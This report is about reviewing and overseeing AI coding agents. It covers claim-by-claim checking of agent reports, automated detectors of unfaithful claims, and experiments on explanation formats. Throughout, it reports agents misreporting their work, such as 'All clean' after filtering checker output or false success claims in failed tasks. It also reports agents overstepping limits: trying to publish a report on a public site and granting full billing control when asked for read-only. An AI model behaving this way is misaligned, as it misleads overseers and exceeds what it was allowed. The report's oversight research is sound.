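A reviewer should start by splitting the report into separate claims, because one sentence can contain several. "I fixed the start-up error and all tests pass" contains a claim about the code's behaviour and another about a test run, and either could be false. An average report has about six claims, so listing them doesn't take long. The reviewer can then pick out the claims that affect whether to merge or deploy the change. For example, a claim that a fix is already in a pull request needs checking right away, while the count of items on a to-do list can usually be checked later.

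For each important claim, the reviewer finds the command, diff or test result that would support it. That evidence has to come from the version of the code the claim is about and cover the conditions the claim covers. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The reviewer also needs the full output. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study filtered a code checker's output down to one line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean". That line showed only that the checker had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

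Suppose the agent that worked on the missing tables had written, "I added the set-up calls to the start-up file, so the tables now exist before anything queries them. All tests pass." The reviewer might find the following (the log details are invented).

| Claim | Where to look | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent added the set-up calls | The diff | Two new lines in the start-up file, so the claim is true |
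| The tables now exist before anything queries them | The log, for a restart and a list of tables | The agent never restarted the server, so nothing supports the claim |
| All tests pass | The test output and the time of the last edit | The tests passed after the last edit, but none of them uses the database |

Only the claim about the tables would settle whether the bug is gone, and no evidence supports it. The passing tests make the report look better supported than it is.

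Next, the reviewer looks for what the report leaves out. This is a separate step because Park and colleagues found that readers often overlook omissions. The reviewer can check whether the report covers every part of the original request, and compare the list of changed files with the files the agent mentions. The reviewer can also look at failed commands, especially any that the agent never reran successfully. For a review or an audit, the most useful list is of the files the agent never opened, which software can produce from the log.

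Vague verbs can hide an omission. In OverclaimBench, agents wrote that they had "evaluated" 210 work items or "cross-checked" 240 proofs when they had opened only a fraction of the files. A reviewer who sees such a verb should ask which files the agent opened and check the answer against the log.

Finally, the reviewer reruns the most important check under conditions as close as possible to real use. For the database fix, this means restarting the server with an empty test database and listing the tables. Rerunning all the agent's tests would take longer and wouldn't reveal the bug. If the most important claim is that the change was submitted or deployed, the reviewer should open the pull request or look up which version is running.

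Independent checks may also discourage false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service conversations in which agents handled flights, shop orders or phone problems. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed flight tasks and 47% of failed shop tasks, but in only 3% of failed phone tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks differed in other ways, and only one of the three kinds let the customer check, so the comparison doesn't prove that checking caused the lower rate. Still, a developer who tries a fix while the agent is working will find out sooner if the agent's claim of success is false.

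Yang and colleagues recommend making these checks routine rather than waiting for something to look wrong. In the cases they studied, no one discovered a problem until a user challenged the agent. A team can build much of this checking into its existing process. For example, software can run the agreed test on the final version of every pull request and show the result beside the agent's claim.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's session and turns it into a diagram linking each conclusion to the commands, files and tests behind it. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and work backwards. A fixed program extracts the records, but a model groups and connects them, so a missing link may be the tool's mistake rather than the agent's. The paper demonstrates the tool on two examples and doesn't test whether it helps reviewers catch more errors.

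### Automated detection

Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that does much of this checking automatically. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report, compare them with the records from before the agent wrote the report, and judge each claim, attaching the evidence. Its instructions draw on the four categories of error. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

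They report a macro-F1 score of 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the baseline. This score combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are inaccurate, and recall is the share of inaccurate claims that the detector flags. F1 is a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

For inaccurate claims, FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98%, for an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for accurate claims was 97.21%. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, so inaccurate claims count as much as accurate ones even though there are fewer of them. A detector that labeled every claim accurate would classify about 79% of these claims correctly, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

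The average is less useful to a reviewer than the number of errors. These counts follow from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Inaccurate claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Accurate claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector missed about one inaccurate claim in eight, so a report without any flags can still be wrong. Its false alarms often occurred because it was too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it. In another case, strictness helped it detect that an agent had promised "infinite scroll" but built a page with a "Load more" button, a mismatch the baseline missed.

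The results may make the detector look somewhat better than it is. All the reports came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their sessions, and Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector. They also compared two complete systems, so the improvement may not come from the four categories. When the records show no test of a claim, a detector can flag the claim as unsupported, but someone still has to test it to find out whether it is true.

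Asking a model for an overall verdict seems to work much less well. Advani asked five models whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, using several sets of instructions. Each judge was scored on how often it rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges tended to rate agents as successful if their final messages sounded confident. A simple program trained on word patterns in the conversations scored 0.83, though it would need retraining for other kinds of work. The judges included older models such as GPT-4o, so a current model might do better. Even so, a team that uses a model to check reports should have it compare each claim with the records instead of asking whether the agent succeeded.

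Agents trained to satisfy a detector might learn to avoid its alarms without becoming more accurate, or they might hedge everything. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error, but the developer would no longer know where the agent had added the tooltip. A better correction would list those places and name the missing one.

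A safer use is to run the detector before the developer sees the report and send any flagged claims back to the agent, which can run the missing check or narrow the claim. Yang and colleagues propose testing this but haven't done so. For the plugin that hung, the agent could have reported that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in client and that nobody had tried it with the real one.

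## Setting how much the agent explains as autonomy rises

All of these checks take time, and a developer who delegates more work has less time for each piece of it. Having the agent explain less can help, but a developer who is told too little can't step in when something goes wrong.

### The case for explaining less per action

People make fewer decisions at higher autonomy levels, so they need fewer reasons from the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and attributed its decisions to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. If the agent wrote a paragraph to justify each edit, it would mostly be explaining choices the user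 had already left to it.

Agents also produce more output than people have time to read. Each prompt in those sessions led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. At 240 words a minute, that takes ten minutes to read, or 40 minutes for a typical session of four prompts. Some of the output is presumably code the developer would look at anyway. But the people who delegate most get the most to read. Novices at a task got about 600 words per prompt, and experts got 3,200.

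Narrating routine steps can also hide the exceptions. A developer who skims 80 lines such as "Reading the start-up file" could easily miss "Test database unavailable, using the shared one." *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output.

Language models have a similar problem with long records. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, used 100 real coding sessions in which the developer later objected to one of the agent's decisions. They cut off each record before the objection and asked a model to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. Three models, working from the plain record, cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions but 42% of the longest third. Longer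 sessions may be more complicated. Still, models don't get bored, so boredom can't be the only reason that evidence is harder to find in long records.

### How oversight changes with experience

Developers tend to stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

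Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day and may have worked differently from the start. Users who approve each action can also refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The rise to 9% therefore doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely.

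It also doesn't show that they catch the mistakes that matter. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also predate Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default, so a high rate of automatic approval is now weaker evidence of how much a developer trusts the agent.

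The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. A developer facing that choice needs a comparison of the options, even if they haven't read the agent's earlier output. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

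### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, the company had nearly reached its goal. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

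| Share of pull requests | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the percentages and the growth figure start from the same period, then for every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to 99.

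The company's code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is some evidence that people can safely review many changes lightly. But these measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, and nobody reverses a change until they notice a problem with it.

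He et al. measured how people reviewed code, not how well agents explained it. Still, if a reviewer comments on only about three changes a month no matter how many arrive, adding a long rationale to every change is unlikely to get each one reviewed carefully. Explanations would be more useful if they helped the reviewer choose which changes to examine.

### The case for keeping people informed

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. They draw on the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose the skill and the awareness of what is happening that they still need to take control when it fails. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

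A developer might read only one-line summaries for a month, all of them true. If the server then fails at night, the developer has to learn how the start-up code works, what the set-up routine does and which programs use the tables before repairing anything.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may train agents partly on what users approve, and tired users approve things that are easy to skim. Training could then favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careless approval easier. This is a reasonable worry but not a finding, because theirs is a position paper. Some of its evidence for mental decline comes from self-reports and a study of essay writing.

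Developers share the concern. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 people who used coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the codebase, and 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review. Yet most didn't want constant updates. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Beginners might want more updates, since they have less understanding to rely on.

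Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for a running commentary either. They point out that people rarely engage with every detail of an explanation, and that an explanation can lead people to adopt the agent's view before they form their own. Their suggestions include reviewing a finished unit of work as a batch and regularly doing some of the work without AI.

Mistakes also waste more work when an agent runs for longer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that less oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what the user wants, and the user may have to discard anything it builds on a misreading. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking part-way helps in *When Should Users Check?*. In their study, which didn't use coding tasks, 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes, sometimes checking only at the end and sometimes at intermediate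 points chosen by a mathematical model. With the intermediate checks, people finished 13.5% faster on average, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

A simplified version of the trade-off shows why. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps of one minute each. Each check takes one minute and never misses an error. When a check finds a mistake, the agent redoes everything since the last check, this time correctly. The table shows the average minutes spent on checks and repeated work.

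| When the developer checks | 2% chance of a mistake per step | 0.2% chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| Every 10 steps | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| After every step | 30.6 | 30.1 |

Checking every ten steps is clearly best with the less reliable agent, but the developer might as well wait until the end with the more reliable one. However, people tend to let more reliable agents run longer. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step but runs for ten times as long still has a 45% chance of going wrong somewhere, and the developer could lose five hours of work instead of half an hour.

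Stopping more often doesn't necessarily make people better at correcting an agent, and what they see when they stop matters too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. The strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on their ability to correct them.

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of displays for a web agent, people detected 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with the display organised around requirements and assumptions. They spent six and a half minutes per answer with the first and nearly nine with the second. That is a gain of about 12 percentage points for each extra minute, well above the 3.3 needed to break even in the earlier example. The exact figure means little, because the displays came with different tasks and only 12 people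 took part. But it suggests that extra reading can be worthwhile if it covers what the result had to achieve, rather than the steps the agent took.

### Separate what people see from what the software keeps

A team can partly reconcile the two cases by setting three things separately: what the developer sees without asking, what they can open, and what the software records. The argument about reading time applies only to the first. An unopened log takes no time to read, so greater autonomy is no reason to record less. If anything, the record should be more complete, since nobody was watching the agent work.

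For the database fix, the settings might look like this:

| | Content | As autonomy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by default | "The server now creates the missing tables at start-up. Checked by restarting with an empty test database. Not checked with existing data." | Less about each action, with exceptions first |
| Available on request | The approved plan, why the agent rejected a migration script, the diff and the output of the restart | The same detail, linked to each claim |
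| Kept on record | Every command, result, message and file version, including failed attempts | At least as much |

Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for an overview first, with the details a click away. Of the four displays, they ranked the agent's full log last for general preference but first for checking an answer. People seem to want the log available without having to read it every time.

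However, detail available on request helps only the people who ask for it. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Someone who sees nothing odd has even less reason to look. The software therefore has to show some details without being asked.

### A starting point for each autonomy level

The table below uses the five roles introduced at the start. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating autonomy as a single global setting. A developer may well move between rows in one session, for example as a consultant on the choice of database and an approver for everything else.

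| Human's role | Shown by default | When | What triggers fuller reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The suggestion and the main reason for it | When the developer asks | The agent is unsure, or the suggestion affects security-sensitive code |
| Collaborator | The shared plan, the main alternative and any change to the other person's part | Before work starts and at each handover | The agent wants to depart from the plan or make a change that is hard to undo |
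| Consultant | Open questions, assumptions and a comparison of options | Before a choice that depends on the developer's preferences, and at milestones | An assumption proves false, or the options differ in security or reversibility |
| Approver | A short plan, the effect of any action that needs consent, and a report of what the agent did and didn't check | Before risky actions and at the end | An irreversible action, a departure from the plan, unresolved uncertainty or security-sensitive code |
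| Observer | Results, exceptions and unsupported claims, in a short digest | At set times, or immediately for an alarm | The same four triggers, with the software pausing the work where it can |

When the developer is only an observer, the agent's explanation of an irreversible action may come too late to prevent the damage. A team should therefore either ban such actions in advance or have the agent wait for consent, which makes the developer an approver for that one decision.

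### What should trigger a fuller explanation

**Irreversible actions** are probably rare enough for the agent to explain each one properly. Anthropic used a model to label nearly a million tool calls by many kinds of agents, and the model labeled only 0.8% irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 40 actions per session would take an irreversible one about every three sessions. The rate for coding agents may differ, and the model may have mislabeled some calls. Before an irreversible action, the agent should explain what it will change, what can't be recovered, and why a reversible alternative won't do.

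**A departure from the plan** matters most when one approach fails and the agent tries another. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. Sun and colleagues describe a research task in which the agent's fallback method changed how the experiment generated its random numbers. Since most runs contain some small departures, a team could limit alerts to cases where the agent replaces a method, uses a file outside the agreed scope or drops a check. The agent should then explain what it planned, what it did instead and whether the difference affects the result.

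**Uncertainty** is harder to detect because an agent can be confidently wrong, so the software should look for signs of it in the record as well as asking the agent. One useful sign is a claim that no test supports. In another case from Sun and colleagues, the checks on a connection to an outside service had passed using saved responses, and nobody had contacted the live service. The developer would learn more from "I have not tested the live connection" than from a statement that the agent was 90% confident.

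A team can define security-sensitive code partly by location, for example by listing the folders that handle logins, payments and passwords. But a small change elsewhere can alter who has access to what, so the software should also compare permissions before and after the change. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full control of the account. An explanation that it was "setting up billing access" would have been true but useless, because the developer needed to see the access they had requested beside the access they were about to grant.

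Hedwig, a prototype agent built by Shukla and colleagues, shows how software could combine such signals. It scores each proposed action, then allows it silently, allows it with a one-line note, or stops to ask, explaining why it stopped. At the end of a session, it counts the stops required by its rules separately from those the model chose, so a developer can tell whether the rules are too strict.

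Hedwig learns its scores partly from what the developer has approved before. That reduces interruptions, but repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust, as Salerno and colleagues warned. Hedwig also learns to interrupt less when the model reports high confidence, and it doesn't yet take into account whether an action can be undone. A team could use Hedwig's three responses but keep all four triggers active, even after a run of approvals.

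### What has evidence behind it

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes between a control that is only documented, one that researchers have observed in operation, and one that changes an outcome. Most of the autonomy table falls in the first category. No study has compared several depths of explanation at all five autonomy levels, so what goes in each row is a design judgement.

Intermediate checks and fuller explanations for risky approvals have better support. Zhou and colleagues found that intermediate checks saved time on tasks other than coding. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer harmful actions when the prompt gave them more of the relevant facts. The case for showing requirements and assumptions is weaker, because the final interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built around them hardly improved accuracy.

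The triggers have had only limited tests, none of which measured whether they help developers catch more errors. Sun and colleagues added reviews for ambiguity, changed plans and unsupported results to Codex and tried them on five research tasks, all demonstration cases with a known problem to find. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the reviews and in none without them. On the 100 coding sessions, the best model scored only about 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the decision that the developer later questioned.

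Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 edits, using an invented history for a cautious developer. Hedwig stopped for all four edits that a separate model marked as needing a check-in, and for two that it didn't. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, stopped for two of the four. With an invented history for a permissive developer, Hedwig stopped four times, although the separate model marked no edits as needing a check-in. The test shows the system working but gives little evidence of how real developers would respond to it.

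### Dividing up 120 minutes

Suppose a reviewer has 120 minutes a day for 40 changes and spends three minutes on each. The median AI-written pull request in the study by He and colleagues changed 66 lines, so the reviewer would have to read 22 lines a minute, even if they spent no time reading explanations.

They could instead divide the same 120 minutes unevenly, spending one minute on each of 32 routine changes, eight minutes on each of six that need more care, and 20 minutes on each of the two riskiest. One minute is enough to read a two-line summary and the test results, but not to read the code properly. In eight minutes, the reviewer can read the diff and the assumptions and perhaps make one check. In 20 minutes, they can also consider the rejected alternative and try the change themselves.

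To see the benefit of this, suppose that a one-minute review catches 20% of serious errors, a three-minute review 40%, an eight-minute review 60% and a 20-minute review 80%. The other figures are also illustrative.

| Kind of change | Number a day | Chance of a serious error | Minutes lost if the reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 32 | 1% | 60 |
| Needs care | 6 | 5% | 600 |
| Riskiest | 2 | 5% | 6,000 |

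If every change gets three minutes of review, missed errors waste an average of 480 minutes a day. Dividing the same total review time by risk reduces that to 207 minutes, but the result depends on sorting changes correctly. The next table shows what happens if the riskiest changes get one minute each and routine changes get the 20-minute reviews meant for them.

| How the reviewer divides the time | Average minutes lost a day |
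|---|---|
| Three minutes for every change | 480 |
| By risk, with every change sorted correctly | 207 |
| By risk, with one of the two riskiest changes treated as routine | 387 |
| By risk, with both treated as routine | 567 |

One sorting mistake removes about two-thirds of the benefit, and two make the scheme worse than treating every change alike. If reviewers take "routine" to mean "safe to approve unread", a single mistake does more harm, raising the average loss to 451 minutes, almost what it was without sorting.

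An imperfect sorter can still be useful. If it recognises each of the two riskiest changes 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the average loss is about 351 minutes. But on roughly one day in six, it would misplace both. If the sorter is too cautious and moves 14 routine changes into the eight-minute group, the reviewer needs 218 minutes and will probably start skimming to save the extra 98.

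The database fix could easily end up in the wrong group, because it adds only two lines to a start-up file. Its risk depends on what the routine does and whether it runs on live data. An agent that misunderstands the routine will probably also label the change low-risk. The agent should therefore be able to raise a change's risk level but not lower it, and the software should set the minimum level based on what the change can affect.

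The reviewer could also pick two of the 32 routine changes at random each day and spend eight minutes on each, which would add 14 minutes a day. If one risky change slipped into the routine group every day, the reviewer would have about a 72% chance of sampling at least one within 20 working days. The reviewer would also regularly read ordinary code, which they will need to understand if they ever have to take over from the agent.

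## Testing whether explanations improve oversight in a team

The catch rates in the 120-minute example are guesses, and published experiments on explanation formats don't measure how well a particular team's reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. A team can measure this by giving its reviewers agent-written changes with known defects and randomly varying the explanation that comes with each change.

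### Setting up the test

A test works best with only two formats, such as the agent's usual work report and the five-line format suggested earlier, because each extra format requires many more reviews.

The team's own history is a good source of defects for the test. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) takes bugs that people confirmed and fixed, and traces each one back to the pull request that introduced it. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs people had found before merging, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. A team should include both kinds, since a test with only bugs found before merging would probably be too easy.

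It is better to plant a defect before the agent starts than in its finished code, because the agent's explanation would describe the code as it was before the change, and the mismatch may give the defect away. For the missing tables, the team could break the set-up routine, ask an agent to fix the error, and keep the runs in which the agent doesn't notice the broken routine. In those runs, the agent will have written a sincere but wrong explanation, as it did in the real case.

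The test also needs correct changes of similar size, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Someone should carefully check that these changes are correct, because otherwise a reviewer who finds a real bug in one would be marked as raising a false alarm.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) is a good model for the other precautions. The 146 participants reviewed a code change that contained one of two security flaws, without knowing that the study was about security. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug to check whether people who missed the flaw were making an effort. They tested the material on nine people beforehand.

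Software should randomly assign the format a reviewer sees for each change, so that every reviewer uses both formats equally often and every change appears in both. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) used a similar design, in which each participant reviewed two snippets labelled as AI-assisted and two labelled as written without AI. It found that the code author's seniority biased reviews, so all the test changes should appear under the same name.

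### What to record

The team needs three measures:

- the share of flawed changes in which the reviewer identifies the defect (the catch rate)
- the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly rejects
- the time each review takes, including any checks the explanation prompts

A reviewer who rejects a flawed change because of a badly named variable hasn't caught the defect. The team should therefore write its scoring rule in advance, test it, and hide the format from whoever does the scoring. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI code reviewers on planted defects and found that the original hand-scoring had counted findings in four runs where the reviewer's answer was empty.

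Defects also need a severity rating. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automated review as a starting point. Those who had one found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. Counting problems without rating their severity would have made the automated review look more useful than it was.

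*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people use AI advice. It distinguishes overreliance from under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. In most of the studies, people made a decision before seeing the advice and again afterwards, which makes two further measures possible. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first stick to their answer when the AI is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch when the AI is right.

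In code review, the first measure would show whether a persuasive rationale leads reviewers to drop correct objections. But both measures leave out the most important case here, when the agent and the reviewer are both wrong. If a reviewer is about to approve an agent's flawed change, a line such as "I have not run the routine" might change their mind, and neither measure would count this as a success. Asking for a first decision may also make reviewers think harder than they normally would. The catch rate is therefore a better main measure.

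### Why easier measures mislead

People can give higher trust ratings to the explanation format that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged the fat content of meals with an AI's help. The AI explained its advice either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing photographs of similar meals. People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 with photographs), but when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the photographs.

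Better reviewing barely affects the approval rate, because most changes are sound. If 5% of changes are flawed and reviewers catch 30% of those instead of 14%, the approval rate falls by only 0.8 percentage points. If reviewers also reject slightly fewer sound changes, it may not fall at all.

An explanation format can make reviews longer without helping reviewers catch more errors, so reading time alone doesn't show whether an explanation helped. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where it was more complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of closer inspection. Kaufman and Murali found that programmers took about 94 seconds to judge an item without a comment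 and 115 seconds with an accurate comment, but judged no more accurately with it. Reading time is still informative, since people who caught an incorrect item had spent longer on it than people who accepted it (123 seconds against 97).

Interviews can help explain a result. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals, partly by asking a series of "why" questions that lead from a habit to the goal behind it. The paper is a registered report, a plan published before there are results, so it doesn't yet show which habits work. A team could borrow the questions but should ask them after the test, because Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud makes people engage more closely with explanations than they otherwise would.

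### How many reviews the test needs

The number of flawed changes that reviewers must see in each format is roughly:

**n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²**

Here *p1* and *p2* are the catch rates with the two formats. The 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5% chance of finding a difference when the formats are equally good and an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as expected (the test's "power").

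Suppose reviewers start out catching 14% of dangerous commands, close to the 13.6% that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment. To detect a rise to 30%, the team needs about 100 independent reviews per format (7.85 × (0.1204 + 0.21) / 0.0256). Detecting a smaller rise would take far more reviews.

| Change in catch rate | Reviews of flawed changes per format |
|---|---|
| 14% to 40% | About 40 |
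| 14% to 30% | About 100 |
| 40% to 50% | About 385 |
| 14% to 20% | About 610 |

Reviews of sound changes add to this total. Getting 100 reviews of flawed changes takes 200 reviews per format if half the test changes are flawed, and 2,000 if only 5% are.

For example, 20 reviewers could each review ten flawed and ten sound changes over ten weeks, with half of each kind in each format. That gives 100 reviews of flawed changes and 100 of sound ones per format. A team of five would need to find partners or accept that it could detect only very large improvements. Small tests leave a lot of doubt. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), AI auditors found 10 of 12 planted defects, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 55% to 95%.

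Even a test that shows an improvement may not establish whether the new format saves time overall. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 100 defects with the old format and 30 of 100 with the new one, which takes two more minutes to read. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 5 to 27 percentage points. With the earlier figures of 5% flawed changes and 600 minutes lost per missed error, an improvement of 16 points saves 4.8 minutes per change, which is more than the extra reading time. But an improvement of 5 points would save only 1.5 minutes, which is less than the extra reading time.

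### When the same people review repeatedly

The calculation assumes that each review is independent, but one person's reviews tend to have similar results because careful reviewers usually catch more defects than hurried ones. If each reviewer caught either every defect or none, ten reviews by the same person would provide no more information than one review.

When each reviewer uses only one format, the effective number of reviews is roughly:

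**effective reviews = total reviews / [1 + (m − 1)r]**

Here *m* is the number of flawed changes each person reviews, and *r* is how similar each person's results are to one another, from 0 (no more similar than different people's results) to 1 (identical). With ten reviews each and an *r* of 0.2, 100 reviews give about as much information as 36 independent ones. To match 100 independent reviews, the team would need about 280 reviews per format, from 28 people.

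Having everyone use both formats, as in the 20-person plan, avoids much of this problem because each reviewer's general skill affects both results. The analysis still has to account for who did each review and which defect it involved. Kaufman and Murali used a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that allows for differences in people's ability and in items' difficulty.

Kwon's study shows what can happen without such an adjustment. An AI reviewer that looked at the code twice found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, against 14 of 24 for one that looked once. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance 1.7% of the time. But each set of 24 runs consisted of three attempts at each of eight defects, and the three attempts at a defect usually all succeeded or all failed. When Kwon treated each defect as one unit, the figure rose to 6.25%, above the usual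 5% limit. Kwon estimates that a reliable answer would take 12 to 25 different defects, and that more runs on the same eight wouldn't help. A team should therefore use about 20 different flawed changes, with each reviewer seeing half of them.

### Auditing the agent's reports

The seeded test measures how well reviewers do, but not how often the agent's everyday reports are wrong. To measure that, the team should randomly sample all the reports the agent wrote in a given period, including those nobody complained about, and have an auditor check each claim against the log and the diff. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator who credits a claim without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work.

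Their own sample contained 162 inaccurate reports out of 435, or 37.2%. The 95% interval is approximately:

**p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]**

With *p* = 0.372 and *n* = 435, the square root is 0.023 and the margin is 4.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 33% to 42%. This interval accounts only for random sampling error. Mistakes by the auditors could shift all of it, and it should be somewhat wider if several reports came from the same session. A team can reduce these problems by taking one report per session and having a second person independently check some of the audits.

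A smaller audit can still show whether inaccurate reports are common. With 50 reports and the same rate, the interval would run from about 24% to 51%. But 50 reports a month are too few to show whether a new format has made the agent more accurate. Detecting a fall in the rate of inaccurate reports from 37% to 27% would take about 340 reports before the change and 340 after it.

### What can distort the results

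**Reviewers who know they are being tested** may look harder than usual, particularly if they know that defects are common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests. They missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same cases in an announced test, they missed 12%.

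The radiologists knew about the announced test, and half of its cases showed cancer, compared with about 1% in their normal work. Rarity alone can make people miss many more targets. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

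A software team could likewise ask reviewers to agree to occasional unannounced test changes, which the software would prevent anyone from merging. If that is impractical, the team can announce the test without saying what it measures. Reviewers will then probably read more carefully than usual, which would make the catch rates too high and may distort the measured difference between explanation formats, because careful readers don't need a format that works for skimmers. Reviewers also need a promise that managers won't use the results to judge them.

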